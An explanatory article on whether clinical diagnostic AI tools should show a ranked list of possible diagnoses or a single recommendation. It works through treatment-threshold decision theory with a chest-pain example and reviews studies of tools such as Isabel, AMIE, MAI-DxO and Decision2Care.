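# When a clinical AI should list possible diagnoses and when it should recommend one

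## Diagnostic support tools and the errors they can cause

A diagnostic support tool is a computer program that helps a clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) work out what is wrong with a patient. The clinician enters symptoms and findings, or the program takes them from the medical record, and the program returns one or more diagnoses that could explain them. These tools are one type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates part of this field. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that people use the term "clinical decision support" in different ways, and that it can also cover alerts and reminders, order sets, documentation templates and reference information.

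Developers of a diagnostic support tool must decide whether it should list several possible diagnoses or recommend one. Each choice can lead clinicians to make a different kind of error.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A clinician usually has a few candidate diagnoses in mind before the patient has finished describing the problem. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors’ Reasoning* (2022), a machine-learning paper, describes the questioning that follows as exploration and then confirmation. In its account, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis in mind throughout. This is the set of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood.

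*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. The doctor may think first of acute coronary syndrome, in which a narrowed or blocked artery deprives the heart muscle of blood. The doctor also keeps in mind aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), and so can change the plan quickly if the heart turns out to be fine.

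Each new piece of evidence changes how likely these diagnoses are. A raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, makes a coronary cause more likely. Tearing pain that spreads to the back, or a difference in blood pressure between the arms, suggests an aortic dissection, which a CT scan of the aorta can confirm or rule out almost conclusively.

Diagnosis rarely ends in certainty. The doctor acts once a disease is probable enough that treating is better than not treating, a level that decision theorists call the treatment threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blood thinners are standard treatment for a coronary blockage but can kill a patient whose aorta is tearing, so a doctor has good reason to consider such a tear, called aortic dissection, even when it is unlikely. Doctors use the term "must-not-miss diagnosis" for any condition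 dangerous enough to warrant this.

### What a tool can show

For the man with chest pain, a ranked list might put acute coronary syndrome first, followed by aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism and pericarditis. A single recommendation names only one diagnosis or action. For decades, many electrocardiogram machines have printed a single diagnosis above the heart tracing, such as "acute myocardial infarction" (a heart attack).

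A risk score gives a number instead of a diagnosis. For example, emergency doctors use the HEART score for chest pain. They assign zero to two points to each of five items (history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin), and the total indicates the patient's chance of a major cardiac event in the following weeks. An alert appears unprompted, for instance when a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient whose record shows a recent brain haemorrhage. A step-by-step explanation shows how the findings lead to a conclusion, for example that the pain is typical, the electrocardiogram is abnormal and the troponin is rising, so a heart attack is the most likely cause.

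Diagnostic support tools can display similar-looking lists that carry different information. Visiba Care's decision support tool gives each possible diagnosis a probability from 0% to 100%, which it calculates from an automated chat before anyone has examined the patient. Isabel, another program that lists diagnoses, shades its entries from beige to dark orange. Isabel Healthcare's *Optimising your differential diagnosis with Isabel Pro* warns that the score behind the shading reflects how well a disease matches the findings entered, adjusted for factors such as age and geography. The score is not the patient's probability of having the disease, so a doctor who reads dark orange as "80% likely" has misread it.

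### From list generators to language models

The idea of diagnosis as calculation predates diagnostic software. *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools*, an overview of reviews, traces it to 1959, when Ledley and Lusted described diagnosis as a problem of probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. According to *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications*, the first prominent consultation program was MYCIN, which dealt with infections and helped choose treatments for them.

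In the early 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I to capture the diagnostic expertise of Jack Myers, who chaired internal medicine there. QMR (Quick Medical Reference) grew out of that work. A laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital began developing DXplain in 1984 and released it in 1986. DXplain takes in signs, symptoms and laboratory results and returns a list of diagnoses, with the evidence for each and suggestions for what to check next.

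By the 1990s several such programs were on sale, but there was little evidence of how well they worked. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases from ten expert clinicians. A 2016 meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled the studies available by then. On average, QMR retrieved the correct diagnosis in 64% of cases, DXplain in 68%, Iliad in 62% and Isabel in 89%. Results varied widely between studies (the confidence interval for Iliad runs from 38% to 86%), so these averages are a poor basis for ranking the products.

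Isabel dates from about 2000 and is still on the market. It was tested in a trial in emergency departments. Isabel Healthcare now advertises that the tool includes the correct disease in its first ten suggestions 96% of the time (*Isabel DDx Companion*), a higher figure than the meta-analysis found.

The older programs produced lists because their designers built them to do little else. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept ordinary prose. The same model can return a list, a single answer or a page of reasoning, depending on its instructions, so the builder of a diagnostic tool now chooses the format.

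Some of these systems also take the patient's history. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. AMIE keeps a working list of possible diagnoses throughout the chat and bases its questions on that list and on gaps in the information. The patient's doctor then received the transcript, a summary and the list. The researchers read the charts eight weeks later and found that the list had contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three entries had contained it in 75%. A list cut off at three would therefore have left out the final diagnosis in about 15% of cases. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the list improved diagnosis.

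### The tools clinicians use in 2026

Doctors have taken up AI quickly, but mainly for tasks other than diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of respondents had at least one AI application in their practice. While 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

OpenEvidence, a question-and-answer service based on medical literature, is free to US health professionals. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that the service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of their queries, which would be roughly 37 million out of 270 million. A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), points out that three of the study's authors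 work for OpenEvidence. The study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients.

Several of the leading products give an answer first. OpenEvidence gives concise replies with links to the sources, according to Philip and Kurian's review for medical librarians, *OpenEvidence* (2026). UpToDate Expert AI, which draws on a long-established medical reference, divides each response into assumptions, a direct answer and clinical context, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. It can present a differential as a table, with the rationale in a side panel. Glass Health's *Clinical Decision Support* also gives a direct answer with citations by default. When the clinician requests a differential or signals uncertainty, it lists the most likely diagnoses, plausible alternatives, and rare but critical conditions that the clinician must exclude.

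OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January with cited answers as a main feature. One publicity image shows a table of diagnoses with likelihoods, but the company does not describe that as the standard layout. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT for Clinicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that it is free to verified clinicians in the United States.

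Isabel still starts with a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with red flags marking diseases that could cause severe harm if not treated quickly. Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel DDx Companion with ChatGPT Integration* (2025) describes a language model that clinicians use only after the list appears, to explain a diagnosis or compare two to five they have picked from the list.

These defaults matter because people often don't change them. A doctor who asks an answer-first tool a narrow question may never see an alternative diagnosis unless they think to ask for one.

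### Four biases

Two of the relevant biases, anchoring and premature closure, occur even when no computer is involved. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first hypothesis or number encountered. For example, a doctor who has read "migraine" in a referral letter may give too little weight to the patient's fever and stiff neck, which suggest meningitis. Premature closure means no longer looking for other diagnoses once one seems to fit. For example, a breathless patient's X-ray shows a patch of pneumonia, the doctor prescribes antibiotics, and nobody looks for the clot that is also in the lung. The two biases often occur together but act at different stages, since anchoring distorts how a doctor weighs the evidence and premature closure stops the doctor from collecting it.

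Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. For example, an electrocardiogram machine might print "normal" on a tracing that shows the first signs of a heart attack, and a busy doctor might sign it without studying it. Without the printed interpretation, the doctor would probably have read the tracing.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many irrelevant or false ones. For example, a doctor who has dismissed thirty drug-interaction warnings in one morning may also dismiss a warning about an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding in a patient on warfarin. Each dismissal is reasonable given the earlier warnings, so telling doctors to pay more attention is unlikely to help much.

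### Three ways to go wrong with a tool

These biases can cause three types of error, distinguished by what the tool showed and what the clinician then did.

| What the tool did | What the clinician did | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gave incorrect advice | Followed it | Commission error |
| Gave no prompt | Failed to act or to consider something | Omission error |
| Gave correct advice | Overrode it | Wrongly rejected advice |

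Studies use these names differently. Harada and colleagues use "omission error" for a physician's failure to accept a correct suggestion, which the table calls wrongly rejected advice. Other studies use it for cases where a clinician missed something because the tool did not mention it. The two errors need different remedies, because clinicians who reject good advice may trust the tool too little, while those who miss what it fails to mention probably trust it too much. A hospital that reads "omission errors fell" therefore needs to find out which kind fell.

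Lists make commission and omission errors even harder to tell apart. If the correct diagnosis is missing from a list of ten and the doctor picks the fourth entry, that decision is both a commission error, because the doctor followed incorrect advice, and an omission error, because the doctor failed to consider a diagnosis the tool left out.

Harada and colleagues gave 22 physicians at one Japanese university department 16 written cases, with two minutes for each, and asked for up to three diagnoses per case. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's top ten diagnoses, which by design lacked the correct one in eight of the cases. In those eight, 56% of the diagnoses this group gave were on the list. Some of that overlap is coincidence, since physicians without the list thought of many of the same diseases. Their overlap was about 15 percentage points lower, and that difference is a fair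 estimate of the list's influence. The experiment was small and the analysis exploratory, but it shows that a list can steer doctors towards its diagnoses even when the correct one is missing.

### The trade-off

A single answer takes seconds to read, and the clinician only has to decide whether to accept it. This helps in a crowded emergency department when the answer is right, but a wrong answer is easy to follow because nothing on the screen suggests another possibility. A tool that answered "acute coronary syndrome" for the man with the tearing aorta would point his doctor towards blood thinners.

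A list can remind a doctor of a forgotten diagnosis, but it also takes attention to sort through. Harada and colleagues observe that physicians usually pursue about three diagnoses in daily practice, so a doctor given ten or twenty has to discard most of them and may discard the right one.

The list can also look complete when it is not. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* describes a system from the company Ubie that asks patients about 20 questions and then shows the physician ten ranked diagnoses. In earlier data, the final diagnosis was among those ten only half of the time. The physician sees ten plausible diseases either way and cannot tell from the screen whether the correct one is among them.

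## Deciding whether to list diagnoses or recommend one

Whether a clinical AI should recommend one diagnosis depends on how likely that diagnosis is and what happens to the patient if it is wrong. Doctors face the same question when they treat a disease they have not confirmed. Decision theory has had a rule for this since the 1970s, and it applies to diagnostic tools with little change.

### The treatment threshold

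In the simplest case, a doctor suspects one disease, has one treatment for it and can do no further tests. The patient may or may not have the disease, and the doctor may or may not treat, which makes four possible outcomes. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for the treatment threshold in such cases. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation.

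Each outcome gets a utility, a number that stands for how good it is for the patient. The benefit of treatment, B, is the utility of being sick and treated minus the utility of being sick and untreated. The harm, H, is the utility of being well and untreated minus the utility of being well and treated. If the disease has probability p, the doctor who treats gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is therefore worth

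pB − (1 − p)H

The two choices are equally good when this comes to zero. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p∗ = H / (B + H)

The doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above p∗. This threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 50% when the two are equal, 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm, and 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold for treatment. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain of cancer before giving it to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion. A tool that recommended a diagnosis whenever its probability passed, say, 60% would do so too late for malaria and far too early for lung cancer.

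### A patient with chest pain

The method also works when a patient has more than two possible conditions, as most do. Suppose a tool gives a patient with chest pain a 70% probability of pulmonary embolism, 20% of aortic dissection and 10% of muscular pain. The doctor is considering blood thinners, which help against an embolism, do some harm if the pain is muscular and can kill if the aorta is tearing.

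The table lists a utility for each case, relative to withholding the drug. These utilities are illustrative and don't come from a study. The expected value of treating is the sum of each case's utility multiplied by its probability.

| Diagnosis | Value of anticoagulation | Probability before a scan | Contribution | Probability after a scan | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | +10 | 70% | +7.0 | 88% | +8.8 |
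| Aortic dissection | −60 | 20% | −12.0 | 2% | −1.2 |
| Muscular pain | −5 | 10% | −0.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| **Expected value** | | | **−5.5** | | **+7.1** |

Before the scan, embolism is more than three times as likely as any other diagnosis, but treating it at that point would on average leave the patient worse off, so the tool should not recommend treatment yet.

Now suppose a chest CT scan shows no sign of a tear, and the probabilities move to 88%, 2% and 10%. The expected value becomes +7.1, so the doctor should treat. If the probability of muscular pain stays at 10%, treating is the better choice when the probability of dissection is below about 12%.

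The threshold formula gives the same result if the two alternatives are grouped as "no embolism". Before the scan, most of that group is dissection, so the average harm of treating someone in it is about 42 and the threshold is 81%. After the scan, the group is mostly muscular pain, so the average harm is about 14 and the threshold is 59%. The scan therefore raised the probability of embolism from 70% to 88% and also lowered the threshold by changing which alternative was more likely. A tool that shows only the probability of its leading diagnosis doesn't show the doctor that the threshold has fallen.

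All of this takes the tool's percentages at face value, which is safe only if they are well calibrated.

### Committing to the next step

Before the scan, the doctor could treat, withhold treatment, or test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended their model to cases where one more test is available. The model then has two thresholds instead of one. Below the "testing threshold", the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the disease is so likely that the doctor should treat even after a negative result, so there is no reason to test. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and act on the result.

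The positions of these thresholds depend on the test's sensitivity (Se), the share of sick people it correctly identifies, and its specificity (Sp), the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In the notation used above, the formulas that de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give are:

Testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

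Test-treatment threshold = Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B]

A good test widens the gap between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues review, clinicians' decisions implied a treatment threshold of 74.5% for possible lung tuberculosis in a stable outpatient with HIV. With a rapid genetic test available, the testing threshold was 6.2% and the test-treatment threshold was 96%. Running the test is the right choice when the probability of tuberculosis falls between those two values.

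The chest-pain patient is in the same position. Suppose the scan has two possible results. In about 80% of such patients, it gives the reassuring result shown in the table, and the doctor treats, with an expected value of +7.1. In the other 20%, it puts the probability of dissection at 90%, and the doctor withholds the drug, with a value of zero. Scanning first then has an expected value of about +5.6, compared with zero for withholding the drug without a scan and −5.5 for treating immediately.

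A builder therefore doesn't have to choose between a list and a recommendation, because the tool can recommend an action instead of a diagnosis. It can show all three diagnoses, marked as unresolved, and still recommend scanning the chest before giving any blood thinner. The doctor gets a clear instruction and can see the reason for it, since the dissection is on the list.

The next step need not be a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the term "decision threshold" rather than "treatment threshold" because some decisions don't involve treatment, such as referring a patient to a better-equipped hospital. A clinic without a scanner could send the chest-pain patient to a hospital that has one before settling the diagnosis.

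### When to commit to a diagnosis and when to list several

Recommending one diagnosis makes sense when the alternatives are improbable and none is dangerous enough to matter at a low probability. It also makes sense when every remaining alternative leads to the same management. If the only doubt about the chest-pain patient were whether the clot was in the lung or still in a leg vein, the doctor would give anticoagulants either way, because the expected value of treatment would be positive however the probability was split between the two. A longer list would give the doctor more to read without changing the treatment.

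In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft count a diagnostic AI's answer as correct if it is close enough to the truth that the patient's management would stay largely the same. For example, one doctor may write "bacterial endocarditis" (an infection of the heart's lining) and another may also name the bacterium, but both may treat the patient identically.

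A list is the better output early in the work-up, when the tool has little information. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases, running it five times on each. With only the patient's history, the true disease ranked first in the differential in 71.4% of runs, so recommending only the top diagnosis would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time. After the examination, blood tests and imaging, the true disease ranked first in 93.3% of runs.

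Unfortunately, language models do worst at differentials early in a case, when a list is most needed. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading models at successive stages of a case. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at producing a differential. Builders should therefore check the list most carefully at the early stage.

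Missing data is another reason to list diagnoses rather than recommend one, especially when the missing item is the test that would settle the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues took the completed charts of 37 patients with pancreatitis, removed the results for lipase and amylase (pancreatic enzymes used to diagnose it) and asked for the diagnosis again. Accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information from the same charts made no difference. When such a result is missing, a tool can name the test and keep the diagnosis on the list until someone has done it.

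A must-not-miss diagnosis is another reason to give a list, but a short list ranked by probability alone can omit it. After the scan, dissection (a torn aorta) has a probability of only 2%, compared with 10% for muscular pain, yet it reduces the value of treating by more than twice as much (1.2 compared with 0.5). A list of only the two most probable diagnoses would include muscular pain but omit dissection.

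### How systems that work step by step decide to stop

Some diagnostic systems now choose their own questions and tests, so they also have to decide when they have enough information. Nori and colleagues trace this approach to a 1968 program for sequential diagnosis, in which each result determined the next question. Later programs used explicit probabilities and utilities, but few hospitals adopted them. Experts had to supply the probability of every finding in every disease, and language models make most of that work unnecessary.

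The best-known recent example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), in which one language model plays five doctors who confer after each result. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. The second picks up to three tests that would best separate them. The third, a "challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees to ask the patient something, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis if its certainty exceeds a threshold.

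In a transcript that Nori and colleagues published, MAI-DxO kept a list of possible diagnoses while settling on a next step at each point. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and aorta. MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, in which certain white blood cells build up in the tissues, and then lymphoma. It ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4, along with some routine ones. The simulated IgG4 result was normal, so MAI-DxO kept all three diagnoses but moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third, then ordered a biopsy.

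Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October, accompanied by Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Each case opens with a few sentences about the patient. A second language model holds the full file and releases a finding only when the system or doctor requests it, and it makes up plausible results for tests that the original report does not mention. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

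A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), compares the panel with the underlying model on the difficult cases, which helps show how much of this comes from each.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 within MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |

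GPT-5 alone achieved most of the accuracy. The MAI-DxO panel added about four percentage points and cut the cost by a third, it seems mainly by stopping the model from ordering test after test for a wrong diagnosis. One patient, for example, had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and loose teeth to a past gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

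One variant in the 2025 version of the study had to answer immediately from the opening sentences, and another could ask questions but not order tests. Among ordinary language models, those that ordered more tests tended to be more accurate. A system, like a doctor, can close a case prematurely. Nori and colleagues think weaker models saved money by considering fewer diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

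Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none, which matters when deciding whether it should recommend a single diagnosis. None of the patients in the difficult cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. The physicians were also generalists working alone, on cases many of them would normally have referred to a specialist. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

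Decision2Care's stopping rule is easier to inspect. In each round, its model assigns a probability to every available action, such as examining the patient, ordering blood tests, requesting a scan or giving the final diagnosis. A separate program with fixed rules then carries out the most probable action. The program orders a particular blood test if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.50 that the patient needs it now. The work-up ends when "final diagnosis" is the most probable action, when no other actions are left, or after 30 actions. In 97% of runs, it ended because the model chose to give the diagnosis.

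Decision2Care's final answers were correct in 86.5% of runs. This is lower than the share of runs in which the true disease ranked first in the differential, because the final answer had to be a specific billing code rather than one of 12 named diseases. Language-model agents that write out their reasoning scored between 86.1% and 91.7% on the same admissions, but took over 90 seconds per admission, compared with about two for Decision2Care.

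Because the system records its probabilities after every step, a reviewer can see when stopping early would have led to a wrong diagnosis. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, Decision2Care assigned a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, or inflammation of the removed gallbladder, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. New evidence moved the true disease into first place in 22.7% of cases and out of first place in only 0.7%.

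Bao and colleagues also tested a rule for handing cases to a clinician. After the work-up, the model estimated the probability that its own diagnosis was right, and the researchers sent every case below 0.70 for review. The model's diagnosis was correct in 265 of the 269 cases that were not sent. The other 277 cases, about half of the 546 total, included 67 of the model's 71 errors.

In each of the four errors that the system did not send for review, a single imaging report had raised its confidence. One patient had gallstone pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report called the findings compatible with acute cholecystitis. The system adopted that diagnosis and never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the lipase result to the chart, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the case for review. The researchers have not yet tested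 whether the system's confidence is calibrated, and all the records were historical, so no doctor has used the system with a patient.

Neither system's published stopping rule accounts for how harmful a particular mistake would be. MAI-DxO's benchmark measures whether the diagnosis is right and what the tests cost, so confusing a torn aorta with a clot counts the same as any other wrong answer. Decision2Care uses the same cut-off of 0.70 for every disease. A rule that accepted any diagnosis at 70% would accept pulmonary embolism in the chest-pain patient before the scan, even though treating it at that point has an expected value of −5.5. Builders who adapt either design for clinical use should require more certainty before the system commits to a diagnosis when a mistake would do more harm.

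### The problem of unknown utilities

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the utilities. No study shows that the harm of giving blood thinners to a patient with a dissection is six times the benefit of giving them to a patient with an embolism, and two sensible doctors could choose quite different numbers.

Research on tuberculosis shows how large such disagreements can be. De Rooij and colleagues found only five studies that had estimated the treatment threshold for tuberculosis. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs mostly gave a threshold of 2% to 3%, but clinicians who were asked directly typically said 20% to 50%. Most of these clinicians would therefore wait to treat a patient with a 10% chance of tuberculosis, even though that is well above the calculated threshold.

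The clinicians' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into a decision. One likely reason is that they weigh a death caused by an unnecessary drug more heavily than a death from untreated disease. That preference can be included in the formula, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it is right.

Thresholds also differ from patient to patient. In the South African study, the implied threshold for tuberculosis was 79.6% for stable hospital patients with HIV and 3.4% for unstable ones, because an unstable patient may not survive a missed diagnosis. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that a patient's threshold changes as they improve or deteriorate, and that there is no consensus on the best way to set it. A fixed threshold that a vendor sets in software will therefore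 be wrong for many patients, and may become wrong for a patient within the same day.

Djulbegovic and colleagues adapt the formula to include how bad the patient considers a harm from treatment, relative to a harm from the disease. In an invented example, an untreated disease leads to a serious complication in 40% of patients, and a drug prevents three-quarters of these complications but causes a serious bleed in 3% of patients. The threshold is 0.03 / (0.75 × 0.40), or 10%, for a patient who thinks a bleed and a complication are equally bad, and 30% for one who thinks a bleed is three times as bad.

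They also point out that the original formula does not fit some decisions. For example, a patient who has finished several months of treatment for a clot may ask whether to keep taking the drug. Its purpose is now to prevent another clot, so the "disease" and the bad outcome are the same event, and the formula would count it twice. The doctor should instead compare the patient's risk of another clot with the risk of bleeding.

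Still, any tool that recommends treatment above a fixed probability implies some ratio of harm to benefit, even if its builder never specified utilities. A cut-off of 50% implies that treating a healthy person does as much harm as treating a sick person does good, and a cut-off of 70% implies that the harm is about 2.3 times the benefit. If the builder writes the utilities down, a hospital's doctors can at least see them and object.

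The best choice often doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In the chest-pain example, the figure most open to dispute is the −60 for anticoagulating a patient with a dissection. Before the scan, changing it to −30 would make immediate treatment worthwhile, since the break-even point is −32.5. After a reassuring scan, treatment is worthwhile until the figure reaches −415. If the scan itself is harmless, scanning first is better than both treating immediately and doing nothing at any value between zero and −415, so doctors who disagree widely about the danger of blood thinners could still agree on the scan.

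A real scan carries some risk from radiation, contrast dye and, above all, delay. With the original utilities, scanning remains the best choice until those harms exceed 5.6 points, a little over half the benefit of treating an embolism. The harms are probably much smaller than that for a stable patient. But if a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the harm from delay alone could exceed 5.6 points, and the doctor may have to act on the list without a scan.

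## What lists of diagnoses do to doctors' accuracy

A list of diagnoses can help a doctor only if it includes the correct diagnosis, the doctor would otherwise have missed it, and the doctor recognises it as correct. A list can also do harm by leading the doctor away from a correct diagnosis that is not on the list. Researchers can measure both effects by controlling what the list contains.

### Lists with and without the correct diagnosis

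The Japanese experiment described earlier, with 22 physicians and 16 written cases, did this. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports its main results. The cases described real patients who had needed admission within a day of an outpatient visit. All the physicians read a history that an automated system had taken from the patient, and half also saw the system's list. An answer counted as correct if any of the physician's diagnoses was right.

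| Cases | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without the list | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11.4 |
| Correct diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% | −7.9 |

The cases were split evenly between the two types, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it.

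Physicians who had no list also did much worse on the cases where the software's list omitted the correct diagnosis. The same patients were evidently difficult for both the software and the doctors. This is unfortunate, because doctors most need a good list for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

These figures give a break-even point for how good a list has to be. Suppose it contains the correct diagnosis in a share q of cases. Its average effect on accuracy, in percentage points, is then

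11.4q − 7.9(1 − q)

The net change in doctors' accuracy is zero when q, the share of cases in which the list contains the correct diagnosis, is 7.9 / (7.9 + 11.4), or about 41%. Accuracy would rise by about 9.5 points if the list contained the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, and fall by about two points if it did so in 30%.

The 41% break-even point is a rough guide at best, since neither difference in the table was statistically significant. If every answer is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +23 points for the gain and from about −6 to +22 for the loss, so the data can't rule out that the list never helps or that it never hurts. The study's totals also imply that the physicians without the list got one more case right than the breakdown shows, and that single answer would move the break-even point to 44%.

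The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss don't depend on how good the list is. But doctors who learn that a list is usually right will probably follow it more closely, which would increase both. And the calculation counts all missed diagnoses equally, however dangerous they are.

Checklists are simpler lists that give the same diagnoses for every patient with a particular complaint. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to four groups and gave each student six cases on a computer. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered while gathering test results, then rank them. Two other groups did the same with a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint. In some cases, the checklist didn't include the correct diagnosis.

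Wolf Hautz, one of the researchers, summarises this experiment and a second checklist study in slides on the website of FMH, the Swiss medical association. Accuracy was 75% with a list that included the correct diagnosis, 43% with a list that omitted it, 53% with guidance on the steps to follow and 49% with no help. Compared with no help, a list raised accuracy by 26 points when it included the correct diagnosis and lowered it by six when it didn't. A list would therefore break even if it included the correct diagnosis only about 19% of the time.

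Other checklist studies have found less benefit. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, found no significant difference in errors between those who used checklists and those who did not. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that checklists of this kind often have small effects or help only some clinicians. But a checklist for reading electrocardiograms reduced errors in several studies.

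Published hit rates for diagnostic software fall on both sides of 41%. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, a dedicated expert system listed the correct diagnosis in 56% of 36 cases entered without laboratory results, and two language models did so in 42% and 39%. Isabel's pooled rate of 89% and AMIE's 90% in Boston, where Google's system was tested, are far higher, but they come from different patients. A hospital therefore needs the hit rate for its own patients, at the stage of the work-up when its doctors will see the list.

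### Lists from language models

Google tested an earlier version of AMIE on 302 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*). Twenty American internists took part, with two assigned to each case. Both first wrote a list of up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE. The suggested opening question was what the ten most likely diagnoses were, and why.

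After revision, 51.8% of the lists written with AMIE included the correct diagnosis, compared with 44.5% of those written with search alone. Internists with AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11, while those with search added it to 37 and dropped it from 12. The AMIE group improved by about 21 percentage points and the search group, which started higher, by about eight. Both groups took just over seven minutes per case.

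AMIE did better alone, with the correct diagnosis on 59.1% of its lists, even though it had only the text of the history and the internists also had images and tables of results. Cutting its lists to the length of the internists' lists barely changed the figure, so list length does not explain the difference.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed the internists to find out why they did worse than AMIE. The internists tended to stick to their initial diagnoses, which the study may have encouraged by making them write a list first. Their follow-up questions could also steer AMIE towards diagnoses that the evidence did not support. They wanted AMIE to flag uncertain answers, to help them decide how far to trust it.

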